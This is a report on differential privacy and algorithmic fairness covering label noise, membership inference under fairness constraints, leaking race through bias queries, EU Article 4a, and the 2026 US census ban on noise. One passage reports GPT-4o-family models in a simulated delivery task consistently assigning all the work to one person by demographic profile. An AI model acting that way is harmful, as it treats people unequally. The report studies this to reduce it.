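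The noise variance is also hard to translate into ε. If each record has length at most 1, the simplest guarantee for noisy inputs needs a variance of 8·ln(1.25/δ)/ε². At ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵, that is about 94, which would hide nearly everything about an individual record. The guarantee also covers only the inputs, not the outcomes. Nichani and colleagues cite tighter bounds for particular kinds of training, but measure privacy by the variance itself.

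For real data, where no simple formula exists, they trained a neural network to estimate Chernoff information. The results depended on the dataset:

- On six numerical columns of Adult, with groups defined by sex, the difference between groups hardly changed as the noise increased.
- On US high-school records, where the model predicted whether a student's mathematics score was in the top half, the difference between racial groups rose slightly and then began to fall.
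- On MNIST, where one "group" required telling 3s from 4s and the other 7s from 9s, the difference fell steadily.

The estimates were reliable for up to about 20 or 30 columns. The analysis also assumes a separate classifier for each group, which a lender could not have if it is not allowed to use group membership in its decisions. Nichani and colleagues suggest running such an analysis before choosing a privacy mechanism, to see whether a dataset is likely to cause trouble. The analysis would use private records, so a lender that published the result would need to count it toward its privacy budget.

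### Noise on the group label

Noise can improve fairness more directly if the lender applies it to group membership, because noisy group labels make it harder for a model to treat the groups differently. Makhlouf and Arcolezi (2024) analyse this in *A Systematic and Formal Study of the Impact of Local Differential Privacy* for randomised response, where each person in the training data reports their true group with probability e^ε/(e^ε + 1) and the other group otherwise. The lender trains the model on the reported groups but sees new applicants' true groups. They assume that the model approves an applicant if at least half the people in the training data with the same details, and a reported group matching the applicant's true group, repaid their loans.

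One of their artificial datasets, restated here for 1,000 past applicants, shows how the gap can disappear. Group A has 700 members and group B has 300. Half of each group has large debts. Everyone repaid except the 150 people in group B with large debts. Without noise, the model refuses only those people, so it approves 100% of group A and 50% of group B. With noise, some of the 350 people in group A with large debts report that they belong to group B. Once ε falls below ln(350/150) ≈ 0.85, they outnumber the true members of group B among people with large debts who report belonging to that group. The model then approves everyone and achieves demographic parity, but it also lends to 150 people who will default.

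Makhlouf and Arcolezi prove that this kind of noise never widens or reverses the gap in approval rates between groups among people whose other details are the same. The same holds for the overall gap if those details are independent of group and the original model doesn't favour one group for some values of them and the other group for others.

In practice, groups usually differ in other ways too, and the overall gap can then reverse direction and even grow. The next table restates another of their artificial datasets, which covers 1,000 past applicants.

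| Debts | Group A | Repaid | Group B | Repaid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 270 | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| Medium | 200 | 170 | 440 | 170 |
| Small | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 |

Without noise, the model approves people with small debts in both groups, but people with medium debts only in group A. It approves 46% of group A and 6% of group B. Once ε falls below ln 1.4 ≈ 0.34, the model can no longer separate the groups well enough to treat them differently. It then approves all 640 people with medium debts, because a majority of them (340) repaid. Group A's approval rate stays at 46%, and group B's rises to 94%. The 40-point gap favoring group A becomes a 48-point gap favoring group B, and accuracy falls from 77% to 67%. In Makhlouf and Arcolezi's experiment with a random forest on this dataset, a 39-point gap became a 46-point gap in the other direction.

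Adding noise to the label also can't change a gap that comes entirely from other details. In a third artificial dataset, the model treated people with the same details identically, but the groups' overall approval rates differed by 26 points. That gap did not change even at ε = 0.1.

The theorem for equal opportunity has limited use. It shows that label noise never widens the gap in true-positive rates if people with the same features are equally likely to repay in both groups. But under that condition, the original model already makes the same predictions for people with the same features regardless of group, and adding noise to the labels doesn't change those predictions.

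On real data, the noise usually reduced unfairness a little. The demographic parity gap between Black and other defendants in COMPAS fell from 21 to 15 points, and a similar gap in law-school records fell from 13 to 9. Accuracy barely changed. On German Credit, the gaps moved erratically. Women repaid more often than men among people with a poor credit history, but less often among people with a good one. This violates the assumption behind the theorems.

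Randomised response treats every group label alike, but choosing the probabilities differently can reduce unfairness more. *Optimal Fairness under Local Differential Privacy* (Ghoukasian and Asoodeh, 2025) derives the local DP mechanism that most reduces unfairness in the data, with an exact formula for two groups. It also proves that, for classifiers with the best possible balance between accuracy and discrimination, less unfairness in the data leads to less unfairness in the predictions. In the paper's experiments, the mechanism reduced unfairness in the data more than existing local DP methods did, and accuracy stayed close to that of non-private models.

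### Noise at the moment of decision

A developer can also add noise to a person's group label just before the system makes a decision, which requires no retraining. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness risk and its privacy-enabled solution in AI-driven robotic applications*, tested this with a simulated delivery robot. OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and o1 models had to choose whether Tom, who was 25 and Asian, or Mary, who was 55 and American, should receive a confidential document about leave. Both worked in human resources, and their offices were equally far away. Over 100 runs, the models consistently chose Mary, which gave her all the work.

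The researchers then randomised each person's name, age and race before the models saw them. The more often the profiles were wrong, the more evenly the models divided the work. This follows from the definition of DP. If the noisy attribute satisfies pure DP with parameter ε_A for any two values of the attribute, and a task takes the same amount of work whoever receives it, then the expected workloads of two people in the same situation differ by a factor of at most e^(ε_A). At ε_A = 0.1, one person can expect at most 10.5% more work than the other.

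In their experiment, Liu and colleagues set ε_A to p/(1 − p), where p is the probability of showing the true value, but the correct value for randomised response is the logarithm of that ratio. They also randomise three details separately, so the total ε_A is the sum of the three values. At p = 50%, the profiles reveal nothing and the true ε_A is 0, but their formula gives 1. The trend in their results is still valid despite this error.

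Adding noise to other details gives no such guarantee. In one of their examples, adapted here to a lender, a flawed system approves people in group A only if they have no guarantor and people in group B only if they have one. Half of each group has a guarantor, so both approval rates are 50%. A noisy mechanism then reports "no guarantor" for 90% of people without one and for 70% of people with one, which satisfies pure DP with ε = ln 3. Using these reports, the system approves 80% of group A and 20% of group B.

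The limit on the overall gap between groups also requires the other details to be independent of group. Liu and colleagues call this assumption mild, and suggest removing whatever part of the other details is correlated with group membership. For a lender, that could mean discarding much of what it knows about applicants' incomes and debts. If the lender keeps that information, its model can still treat the groups very differently, however noisy the group label is, because the other details reveal much about group membership.

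## Does making a model fairer weaken its privacy?

A fairness method can make it easier to tell whose records a model was trained on, because many of these methods give the records of small groups more influence over the model. The effect depends on the method, the type of model and the size of the group. Testing a model for bias carries a separate risk, because the tester needs to know which group each person belongs to, and the test results can reveal this.

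### More weight on each record

The reductions method is a common way to train a fair model. It is the non-private version of Jagielski and colleagues' game between a Learner and an Auditor. Each round gives more weight to errors that violate the fairness constraint.

Suppose the lender weights its 12,000 records so that the two groups count equally. If the average weight is 1, each of the 2,000 records from the small group has weight 3, and each of the 10,000 from the large group has weight 0.6. In the earlier example of regularised logistic regression, replacing one record moved the model's parameters by at most 0.0167. That limit is proportional to the record's weight, so it becomes 0.05 for the small group and 0.01 for the large one. If the lender used output perturbation with the same noise that previously gave ε = 1, the guarantee for replacing a record with another from the same group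 would be ε = 3 in the small group and ε = 0.6 in the large one.

Membership inference exploits this influence. If the model fits a woman's record closely, its loss on that record is lower when the record was in the training data than when it wasn't.

### Fairness through memorisation

Chang and Shokri (2020), in *On the Privacy Risks of Algorithmic Fairness*, measured this effect by attacking models trained with and without an equalized-odds constraint. Their attacker guesses that a person was in the training data (a "member") if the model's loss on that person is below a threshold. The success rate is the average of the attacker's accuracy on members and its accuracy on non-members, so blind guessing scores 50%. The attack uses a separate threshold for each subgroup (each combination of group and true outcome). They chose the thresholds knowing who was in the training data, so their figures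 estimate the strongest attack of this kind.

They first trained small neural networks on artificial data, using 30 random splits of 2,500 records. Only about 25 training records came from the smallest subgroup, the members of the minority group with a negative outcome. These are the averages for that subgroup:

| | No constraint | Equalized odds |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on training records | 47.8% | 81.2% |
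| Accuracy on new records | 41.6% | 53.8% |
| Attack success | 60.7% | 68.3% |

The fairness constraint mostly made the networks memorise the smallest subgroup. Attack success changed by at most 1.3 points in the other three subgroups. The constraint cut the equalized-odds gap from 37 points to 0.1 on the training records, but only from 43 points to 27.5 on new records. For one person, attack success rose from 63% to 93%.

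The privacy risk depended on the fairness criterion and the method. Equal opportunity left the risk for this subgroup unchanged, because it does not constrain errors on people with a negative outcome. Equalized-odds adjustment, which changes a finished model's decisions at random, lowered the risk from 63.9% to 55.0% in a separate set of runs. It did so by cutting accuracy on the majority group's negative cases from 86% to 48%, not by fitting the smallest subgroup better.

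Chang and Shokri then trained decision trees on bank-marketing, COMPAS and law-school records. The fairness constraint raised attack success in 18 of the 20 subgroups they examined, usually by less than 5 points. The largest rise, from 71.1% to 81.8%, was for law students in the larger racial group who had a negative outcome. These students made up only 2.7% of the data, so belonging to the majority race did not protect them. The constraint raised accuracy on their training records from 43% to 54%, but accuracy on new students like them rose only from 10.8% to 11.8%.

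Trees that can memorise more also leak more. In the same subgroup, the constraint raised attack success from 56% to 58% for trees at most 5 levels deep, and from 87% to 96% for trees up to 15 levels deep.

### When the risk does not rise

*Auditing Fairness-Privacy Trade-offs*, from July 2026, found that making models fairer did not uniformly increase privacy risk. The researchers tested five fairness methods on six real datasets and one artificial one, with decision trees, random forests and neural networks. They used two threshold attacks and the likelihood-ratio attack, in which the attacker trains many "shadow" models, some with the target record and some without, and fits a normal curve to each set of confidence scores. The attacker then checks which curve better fits the real model's score. The researchers fitted the curves separately for each subgroup because an average over everyone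 can hide a badly exposed minority.

| Method | Effect on attack success |
|---|---|
| Reweighing records by group and outcome | Slightly lower for trees and networks |
| Adding synthetic records to balance the groups | Lower on the bank and COMPAS data, but higher for some subgroups with neural networks |
| Adjusting columns so that groups look alike | Higher in some cases and lower in others |
| Reductions method | Much lower for random forests, but poor results for trees and networks |
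| Calibrated equalized odds, applied to finished predictions | Close to 50%, with large and unpredictable losses of accuracy in some subgroups |

Chang and Shokri used the reductions method, but only on decision trees and neural networks. According to the newer audit, the method may also raise the risk for simpler models, so the two studies conflict little where they overlap. Calibrated equalized odds succeeded, but it leaves the underlying model unchanged, so it would add no protection against an attacker who obtained the unadjusted scores.

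Group size had a more consistent effect than any fairness method. The smallest subgroups were the most exposed under every attack, with or without a fairness method. The researchers explain this with an approximation in which one record's effect on the model's score for that person is proportional to 1/m, where m is the size of the group. A record from the lender's small group would then have five times as much effect as one from the large group. The approximation assumes that each group mostly determines its own part of the model. In that case, reweighing a whole group changes nothing, because the extra weight on one record cancels against the extra weight on the rest of its group. This may be why reweighing did so little harm in the experiments. Weighting matters when groups share parameters or when a penalty limits the size of the parameters, as in the logistic regression example.

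The risk also varied by model type. On the bank data and a US survey of medical spending, it was generally lowest for neural networks, higher for decision trees and highest for random forests.

In *Do Fairness Interventions Come at the Cost of Privacy* (2025), Tian, Zhang and colleagues found that existing privacy attacks worked less well on fair image classifiers than on biased ones. They trained more than 400 face classifiers on data with nine majority-group images for each minority-group image. The fairness methods made the classifiers less confident about most training images, which gave attackers less information to use.

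However, an attacker who could query both the biased and the fair version of a classifier did better. Fairness training shifts the scores of training images differently from those of other images, so comparing the two versions helps show which images were in the training data. The comparison also helped the attacker infer people's sensitive attributes. A lender that replaces a biased model with a fairer one may therefore expose people even if each model looks safe on its own. Training both models with DP would limit what the pair reveals, because DP guarantees compose.

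### Adding differential privacy

DP puts the same upper limit on the accuracy of membership inference for every record, such as 73% at ε = 1, with or without a fairness constraint. Algorithms that protect only the group label don't give this guarantee.

The July 2026 audit combined the fairness methods with private random forests and with DP-SGD at ε = 8 and δ = 10⁻⁵. In most subgroups, attack success fell to within 2 points of guessing. The formal limit on attack success at ε = 8 is almost 100%, so this result shows only that these particular attacks failed in those subgroups.

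Privacy affected accuracy very differently for people with favourable and unfavourable outcomes. On the bank data, private random forests without any fairness method were 35 to 40 points less accurate than ordinary ones for people with the favourable outcome, and slightly more accurate for everyone else. On COMPAS with the reductions method, accuracy fell by 43 to 54 points, to below 5%, for people with the favourable outcome and rose by more than 20 points for the others. The private forests must have given almost everyone the unfavourable label. The researchers attribute many of the apparent gains in fairness to this kind of general decline. Reweighing tended to preserve accuracy better for people with the unfavourable outcome.

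One underrepresented subgroup in COMPAS fared badly on both accuracy and privacy. At ε = 5, it lost between 28 and 45 points of accuracy, depending on the fairness method, and attacks on it still beat guessing by more than 2 points in every case.

### How bias queries reveal a person's group

Many lenders keep race and similar attributes away from the people who build their models. The developers send each model to a compliance team that holds the attributes, and the team returns a number, such as the demographic parity gap. *Can Querying for Bias Leak Protected Attributes?* (Hamman, Chen and Dutta, 2022) shows that these numbers can reveal the attributes.

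Of the 120 new applicants, 100 are in the large group, which has an approval rate of 50%, and 20 are in the small group, which has a rate of 40%. A developer can learn which group a refused woman belongs to by submitting the model twice, the second time with her refusal changed to an approval. If she belongs to the large group, its approval rate rises to 51% and the gap grows from 10 points to 11. If she belongs to the small group, its rate rises to 45% and the gap shrinks to 5. The two models differ in only one decision, so neither would look suspicious.

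Repeating this for every applicant would take about 120 queries, but a developer can manage with far fewer if one group is small. Each answer gives one linear equation in the unknown group memberships. Compressed sensing, a technique for solving such equations when most of the unknowns are zero, needs a number of queries roughly proportional to

N₀ · log(n/N₀),

where n is the number of people and N₀ the size of the smaller group. Hamman and colleagues tested this on 100 people from Adult, about a tenth of them Black and the rest white. They made 40 versions of one model by adding small random changes to its predicted probabilities. The versions had an average accuracy of 86%, and the 40 answers revealed the race of all 100 people. Reporting only the size of the gap, without its direction, doesn't solve the problem, because a developer can still sort people into the two groups and then guess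 which is which.

### Noise for bias queries

The compliance team can add noise to its answers to satisfy DP for each person's group label, but it is hard to decide how much. With 10,000 people in one group and 2,000 in the other, changing one person's label moves the gap by at most about 0.06 percentage points. However, DP has to hold for every possible dataset, including one in which the smaller group has only two people and changing one label can move the gap by 50 points. Laplace noise scaled to that worst case would hide almost any real gap.

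Scaling the noise to the actual data would leak information, because the amount of noise would depend on how many people are in the small group. Smooth sensitivity, which Kobbi Nissim, Sofya Raskhodnikova and Adam Smith introduced in 2007, is a compromise. It multiplies the sensitivity at every possible assignment of labels by e^(−βk), where k is the number of labels that differ from the real data, and takes the largest result. Changing one label then changes the noise level by a factor of at most e^β, which is small enough for DP to hide.

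For m queries on the demographic parity gap, with N₁ people in the larger group, Hamman and colleagues calculate the smooth sensitivity as the larger of

m/(N₁ + 1) + m/N₀ and e^(−ε(N₀ − 2)/(6m)) · (m/(n − 1) + m/2).

They multiply it by 6/ε and by a random draw from the Cauchy distribution, a bell-shaped curve with very heavy tails. This gives pure DP. The table shows the median error their formula implies for a lender with 12,000 people and a total ε of 1.

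| Size of small group | One query, worst-case Laplace noise | One query, smooth sensitivity | Ten queries, smooth sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 35 points | 0.4 points | 3.6 points |
| 200 | 35 points | 3.1 points | Over 100 points |
| 20 | 35 points | 30 points | Over 100 points |

Smooth sensitivity makes bias testing practical for a large minority but hardly helps a group of 20. Private testing is therefore hardest for the people a model is most likely to serve badly. In Hamman and colleagues' simulations with 10,000 people and 1,000 queries at ε = 100, the average error was 9.7 points when the small group had 50 people and 1.0 point when it had 5,000. Their formula implies a typical error of more than 1,000 points for the group of 50, so the simulations probably understate the error for small groups.

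For a single query, the compliance team could reduce the error by releasing noisy counts, as in Jagielski and colleagues' adjustment method. Developers already know every prediction, so the team only needs to release the size of the small group and the number of its members the model approves. With the same Laplace noise as in that method, the typical error for a group of 20 at ε = 1 would be roughly 8 points instead of 30.

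### The law on collecting sensitive data

Privacy law encourages organisations to collect less data, but they can't test for discrimination without knowing who belongs to which group. Hamman and colleagues describe this problem in US finance, where lenders may not ask about race when making credit decisions but must still show that they don't discriminate.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) limits personal data to what is necessary for the purpose. Rastegarpanah, Crovella and Gummadi (2020), in *Fair Inputs and Fair Outputs*, show that this principle can conflict with equal treatment even when no one collects sensitive attributes. Suppose the lender can judge an applicant with an excellent credit score and a secure job without asking about education, but needs to ask other applicants. If it asks only what it needs, people face different questions. If it asks everyone, it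 collects unnecessary data, and if it asks no one, its decisions about those other applicants are less accurate. The paper proves that even an optimal classifier cannot in general avoid all three problems.

The GDPR gives extra protection to "special categories" of data, which include racial or ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation. Sex and age are not on the list, so this protection doesn't apply to a test that compares men with women. The EU's AI Act originally allowed only the developers of high-risk AI systems ("providers") to use special-category data to detect and correct bias. In July 2026 the EU moved this permission to a new Article 4a and extended it to providers of other AI systems and models, and to organisations that use AI systems ("deployers"). The preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) justifies the change on the grounds that bias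 can also come from how a deployer uses a system, or from tools outside the high-risk category.

The current text, on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 4a* page, allows this use only exceptionally and where it is "strictly necessary". An organisation must meet all of these conditions:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be effective.
- It limits reuse of the data and applies state-of-the-art security and privacy measures, including pseudonymisation.
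- It controls and documents access, so that only authorised people see the data.
- No other party receives or accesses the data.
- It deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
- Its records explain why it needed the data.

For deployers and for systems outside the high-risk category, the article permits bias testing but doesn't require it.

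In January 2026, EU data protection authorities asked that the permission remain strictly necessary and clearly limited, the National Law Review reported. The final text kept the strict necessity test, but the digital rights network EDRi still complained in its *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) that the amendment weakens or complicates the safeguards for special-category data.

Article 4a doesn't mention DP, but several of its conditions affect the methods in this report. A lender would have to show that private synthetic data is not good enough before using real race data, but producing synthetic data that includes race requires the real data. Exact answers to bias queries could undermine the access controls by revealing people's race to developers who aren't authorised to see it. The ban on access by other parties makes it hard to give the data to an outside auditor. Once the lender has corrected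 the bias and deleted the data, it would have to collect the data again to check whether the gap returns as its applicants change.

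## What does the US census show about privacy noise and small groups?

Unlike a lender, which can keep its past applicants' records to itself, the US Census Bureau collects records in order to publish statistics from them, some for areas as small as a city block. A federal law, Title 13, forbids it to publish anything that identifies a person. States use the statistics to draw voting districts, and agencies use them to distribute federal money. The Bureau protected the 2020 census with differential privacy. In June 2026 its parent, the Commerce Department, banned that method and all other methods that rely on noise.

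### Why the Bureau adopted differential privacy

For the 1990, 2000 and 2010 censuses, the Census Bureau protected privacy by swapping the records of similar households in nearby areas. Swapping leaves most records unchanged, and each published count limits what the underlying records could be. With enough tables, only one set of records may fit all the counts. An attacker can then link those records to commercial databases that contain names. When the Bureau tested this on 2010 data, it found that an attacker could reidentify more than 52 million people, according to the Georgetown Center for Children and Families' *“Data Privacy” Concerns Could Mean Less Race and Ethnicity Data* (2026). That was about 17% of the population.

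In 2022, Steven Ruggles and David Van Riper objected that the Census Bureau had not checked how many of its matches between reconstructed and real records would occur by chance. Their simulation suggested that most would.

John Abowd, who led the change as the Bureau's chief scientist, and his colleagues answered in a 2023 paper, *The 2010 Census Confidentiality Protections Failed, Here's How and Why*. It showed that an attacker using only published tables could be certain they had reconstructed every record on 70% of blocks, which held 97 million people. On those blocks, the attacker could infer with 95% accuracy the race and ethnicity of 3.4 million people who differed from most of their neighbours. Chance is a poor explanation for this accuracy, because guessing the block's most common race fails for these people. The paper also shows that the people most exposed by exact tables are often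 members of local minorities.

### Which figures received noise

The Census Bureau added no noise to the 2020 state populations, which determine each state's seats in the House of Representatives and its votes in the Electoral College, or to the number of housing units on each block. It did add noise to more detailed figures, including the redistricting file, which reports race, ethnicity and voting-age population by block.

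The Bureau's system, called TopDown, added noise to counts for the nation, then for states, counties and smaller areas down to blocks. It then adjusted the results so that every count was a whole number, none was negative, and the smaller areas added up to the larger ones. The redistricting file had a total ε of 19.61 (17.14 for tables about people and 2.47 for tables about housing) and a δ of 10⁻¹⁰. By the formula for beliefs in the first section, a guarantee this weak rules out almost nothing in the worst case. But the system divided ε among many tables and geographic levels, so a single block's counts can still be very noisy.

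### How far off were the counts for small groups?

The same noise distorts a small group's count more than a large group's, and the Bureau's accuracy target reflected this. In any area with at least 500 people, the largest racial or ethnic group's share was meant to be within 5 percentage points of the true figure at least 95% of the time. The target didn't cover smaller areas or smaller groups within an area. After tribal leaders objected to early test data, the Bureau gave tribal areas their own branch in TopDown's hierarchy so that their populations were measured directly.

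In a 2021 *Science Advances* paper, Christopher Kenny and colleagues tested how the noise affected redistricting, using trial data the Bureau had released that April at ε = 12.2 and ε = 4.5. They found that the Bureau's method systematically undercounted racially or politically mixed precincts, and warned that the data would probably lead states to break the rule that voting districts must have equal populations. In June 2021 the Bureau raised ε to 19.61 for the final file, to make it accurate enough for redistricting and for enforcing the Voting Rights Act. Alabama sued to stop the use of DP but eventually dropped the case, and states drew their maps from the noisy data, as Michigan Public's *A Trump push to cut 'statistical noise' could mean less data* (2026) reports.

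A later study by Kenny and colleagues compared TopDown with swapping, which also introduced errors. Swapping also affected local minorities more than other groups, because the Bureau was more likely to swap households that stood out in their area. The study found the two methods about equally accurate on 2010 data. Their errors were generally no larger than the census's other errors, but could be substantial in places with small populations. Before TopDown's final adjustments, the noisy counts were too inaccurate to use directly, especially for Hispanic and multiracial people.

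Census errors other than privacy noise can be large. A follow-up survey suggested that the 2020 census missed about 3.48% of Florida's population, according to *University of South Florida College Republicans v. Secretary of Commerce* (U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida, 2026). Privacy noise can't explain that undercount, because Florida's total contains none.

One advantage of DP over swapping is that the Bureau can publish exactly how much noise it added. The Bureau kept the swapping rate secret, so researchers could not correct for the effects of swapping.

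### How noise distorts a funding formula

Noise that averages zero can still favour some places over others if an agency uses the noisy counts in a formula. Suppose a state divides $2 million among 101 school districts in proportion to their number of children in poverty. One large district has 1,000 such children, and 100 small districts have 10 each, so the correct payment is $1,000 per child. The state uses counts with Laplace noise of scale 10, which satisfies pure DP with ε = 0.1.

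The noise has a standard deviation of 14 children. For a small district, the noisy count is zero or less 18% of the time. Because a payment can't be negative, the state raises negative counts to zero, which increases the average count for a small district from 10 to 11.8. The budget is fixed, so the extra money for small districts comes from the large district.

| | Each small district | Large district |
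|---|---|---|
| Correct payment | $10,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Average payment if negative counts become zero | $10,820 | $918,000 |
| Average payment if negative counts stay negative | $9,950 | $1,005,000 |
| Chance of receiving nothing if negative counts become zero | 18% | Practically 0% |

The small districts gain 8% on average, but each has an 18% chance of receiving nothing. If the state kept the negative counts, small districts would lose on average instead. Noise in a district's own count also changes the total that the state divides by, which slightly lowers the district's average share, while noise in the other districts' counts raises it. The first effect is larger than the second for a small district and smaller for a large one.

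Fioretto, Tran and Van Hentenryck (2021), in *Decision Making with Differential Privacy under a Fairness Lens*, analyse this kind of bias in general. They call a private data release fair for a given formula if the average error in the payment is the same for every recipient. For a smooth formula, district i's average error is approximately

½ · Var(noise) · Tr(H_i),

where H_i is the Hessian, or curvature, of its payment. (The paper also multiplies by the number of districts, which its derivation doesn't support.) This is the same kind of term that made privacy noise raise a group's loss during training. A linear formula has no curvature, so its average error is zero for everyone.

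The bias appeared when they applied noise to Title I, a federal programme that distributes about $6.5 billion in basic grants to school districts. In New York, small districts typically received too much and large ones too little, and some districts lost up to $42,000. Raising negative counts to zero produces a bias in the same direction in the example. In 2020, David Pujol and colleagues had found similar disparities when ε was small, in *Fair Decision Making Using Privacy-Protected Data*.

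### Thresholds

Some rules base a decision on whether a count passes a cut-off. Suppose a district needs at least 10 children in poverty to qualify for a grant. With the same noise, a district with 12 such children loses its grant 41% of the time, and one with 40 loses it 2.5% of the time. Fioretto and colleagues prove that a single cut-off gives the wrong decision at most 50% of the time. But rules often combine several tests. A district that must pass two tests and is just above both cut-offs fails at least one nearly 75% of the time.

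Both papers studied such a rule for voting rights. In Fioretto and colleagues' version, a jurisdiction must provide ballots and other help in a minority language if it passes two tests:

- More than 5% of the language's speakers, or more than 10,000 people, have limited English.
- More than 1.31% of the people with limited English have less than a fifth-grade education.

Errors were concentrated in jurisdictions close to the thresholds. For example, imagine two jurisdictions where 2% of the people with limited English have less than a fifth-grade education. The first has 300 people with limited English, so the 2% is 6 people and the threshold is about 4. With noise of scale 10, it wrongly fails this test about 41% of the time. The second has 30,000, so the 2% is 600 people and the threshold is 393, and the noise has practically no chance of changing the result. Voters in the smaller community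 are therefore much more likely to lose language help because of the noise, although the share is the same in both.

### Correcting the formulas

Fioretto and colleagues propose replacing a formula like Title I's with a linear approximation, which would remove the bias. In the example, the state could promise $1,000 per child in advance and keep negative counts in its calculations. Each district's average payment would then be correct. However, the total cost would vary around the planned $2 million with a standard deviation of about $142,000, and some small districts would owe the state money.

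Pujol and colleagues suggest paying districts extra so that, with high probability, none gets less than it should. To give each district in the example a 95% chance of at least its correct payment, the state would have to add 23 children to every count, which would cost $2.3 million, more than the original budget. At ε = 1, the noise and the supplement are both a tenth as large. They also propose adjusting the voting-rights rule so that fewer jurisdictions wrongly lose language help, though some that don't qualify would then receive it.

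These studies show how noise can change a formula's results, but they don't measure the effects of the noise in the 2020 census. They used simpler noise than TopDown's. Title I also relies on separate poverty estimates from the Bureau, which combine surveys with tax and other records.

### The 2026 ban on noise

On 4 June 2026 the Commerce Secretary issued an order, DAO 216-26, that applies to the Census Bureau and the Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), which publishes figures such as GDP. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (2026) says that noise "shall not be used for any statistical product". It leaves the agencies two ways to protect confidentiality. The preferred way is to publish less detail (coarsening), for example by rounding, merging categories or giving ranges. The agencies may withhold figures (suppression) only as a last resort.

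The Census Bureau has interpreted the ban to cover swapping and most published synthetic data, as well as DP. This ends methods the Bureau had developed since the 1970s to publish more data on small places and populations, according to the North Carolina Office of State Budget and Management (2026). The order doesn't affect figures already public, including those from 2020.

The order's stated purpose is to give the public accurate and objective information. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* (2026) adds that noise raised concerns that the statistics were less accurate and trustworthy. A Commerce Department spokesperson told NPR that "indiscriminate use of noise infusion" had undermined confidence in the department's products, but did not respond when asked for examples.

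Hart (2026), in *Accuracy, Access, and Confidentiality*, reports that census officials gave a fuller defence at a statistics conference on 2 August. Acting director George Cook described the aim as publishing "more or less what it's collected". Officials also argued that users can see rounding and missing figures, and so can allow for them more easily than for noise. They added that the balance between accuracy and confidentiality is a policy decision. Hart, who leads the Data Foundation, agreed that earlier officials had presented the choice of ε as a technical matter when it was a judgement about acceptable risk.

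The argument about ε is convincing because no theorem determines how much risk is acceptable. But it justifies letting elected officials choose ε, not banning the method. *How Will Methodology Restrictions Affect Demographic and Economic Data?* (Jarosz, Lee and Dick, 2026) reports that several people at the session made a similar objection, accepting that prioritizing accuracy is a policy choice but arguing that experts should choose the methods. The officials supported the ban with anecdotes but no substantial research.

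Cynthia Dwork, who helped invent DP, wrote an open protest that many other researchers signed. In *An American privacy emergency*, Dwork (2026) argues that the order will produce less useful statistics, weaker protection, or both, and that the department skipped legally required procedures. She sees a political motive and cites the Center for Renewing America, a think tank founded by the White House budget director, Russell Vought. The center had complained that DP would make it impossible to determine individuals' citizenship status even if the census asked about it. Dwork replies that the law requires the Bureau to hide this kind of information.

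Some critics of the 2020 method also oppose the ban, according to the Association of Public Data Users' *Explaining Department Administrative Order “Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products” (DAO 216-26)* (2026).

### Lawsuits and possible changes

No lawsuit appears to challenge DAO 216-26 itself. A lawsuit against the 2020 census has reached the Supreme Court, but it no longer concerns DP. America First Legal, a group co-founded by White House adviser Stephen Miller, filed it in September 2025 on behalf of Florida Republicans. The suit originally challenged both DP and the Bureau's method of filling in missing residents of places such as student housing and nursing homes. A three-judge court ruled in February 2026 that the plaintiffs had sued too late.

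Their new complaint left out DP and attacked imputation, the statistical estimates the Bureau uses when it can't get an answer from an address. The court dismissed this complaint too, on 7 July, because the plaintiffs had not shown a harm the court could remedy and were still too late. They appealed. In its *Motion of the Federal Appellees to Affirm*, the Department of Justice asks the justices to uphold the dismissal on those grounds, so a ruling on DP is unlikely. The justices were due to consider the case on 13 November, but the U.S. Supreme Court's docket for *University of South Florida College Republicans v. Lutnick* (2026) showed no decision by 28 November.

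A new administration could revoke the order before the 2030 census, but by then the Bureau will have spent years planning a census without noise. It intends to phase noise out of the American Community Survey, its main annual survey of households, by 2029. In August it indefinitely postponed the release of the survey's latest one-year figures.

### Small counts without noise

Coarsening and suppression also harm small groups more, because small counts reveal individuals. Suppose ten neighbouring counties each have 40 members of a tribe, and the Bureau rounds counts to the nearest 100. All ten counts become zero, and a planner who adds them up to decide whether the region needs a clinic gets zero instead of 400. A county with 40,000 members of a group would keep its exact count. With Laplace noise at ε = 0.1, each county's count would have a standard deviation of 14, which is also a large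 error for a group of 40. But errors from noise partly cancel in a sum, so the planner's total would average 400, with a standard deviation of about 45. The rounding errors don't cancel because they all go in the same direction.

Rounding to the nearest 10 would do less damage but also hide less. If 44 becomes 40 and 45 becomes 50, an observer who knows about 44 of the people can tell whether there is a 45th. Probabilistic rounding avoids part of this problem by rounding at random. For example, it turns 44 into 40 with probability 60% and into 50 with probability 40%, so that the errors average zero. According to Hart, the Bureau will still allow this method for some products, but not for the 2030 census.

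Suppression can remove more than the figure that needs protection. If the Bureau publishes a county's total population and withholds only the count for its smallest group, anyone can work out that count by subtracting the other groups from the total. The Bureau must then withhold a second figure.

Coarse totals can also reveal individual records when they overlap. Dwork's example has two towns in one county, North Bend and South Bend, each with one brewery and one bottling company. Suppose the Bureau publishes the number of employees only for pairs of businesses:

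| Published total | Businesses it combines | Employees (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| South Bend | South Bend brewery and bottler | 40 |
| Brewing | Both breweries | 65 |
| Publicly owned businesses | North Bend brewery and South Bend bottler | 55 |

Adding the last two totals and subtracting the first gives 65 + 55 − 40 = 80, which is twice the number of employees at the North Bend brewery. The brewery therefore has 40 employees, although no published figure describes it alone. To prevent this, the Bureau would have to withhold another total or merge more categories.

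The Bureau accepts that coarsening and suppression can reduce the detail in data on small areas and population groups. At the August session, an official described small groups as "the ones who get hurt the most by disclosure avoidance", according to notes in Talking Points Memo's *Census Bureau Officials Field Questions About Politicization and Data Loss* (2026). Hart understood from the session that the Bureau would discontinue no products, but Talking Points Memo reported that it would stop publishing entire data sets. The Association of Public Data Users warns that even figures for whole counties may be hard to publish, and notes that 33 counties in Kansas have fewer than 4,000 residents.

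The Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) says that coarsening its data through aggregation and rounding allows it to publish more. It is probably comparing coarsening with its older methods, since it had researched noise but not yet adopted it. BEA's statistics also describe businesses and industries, so its experience may tell us little about what will happen to counts of small ethnic groups.

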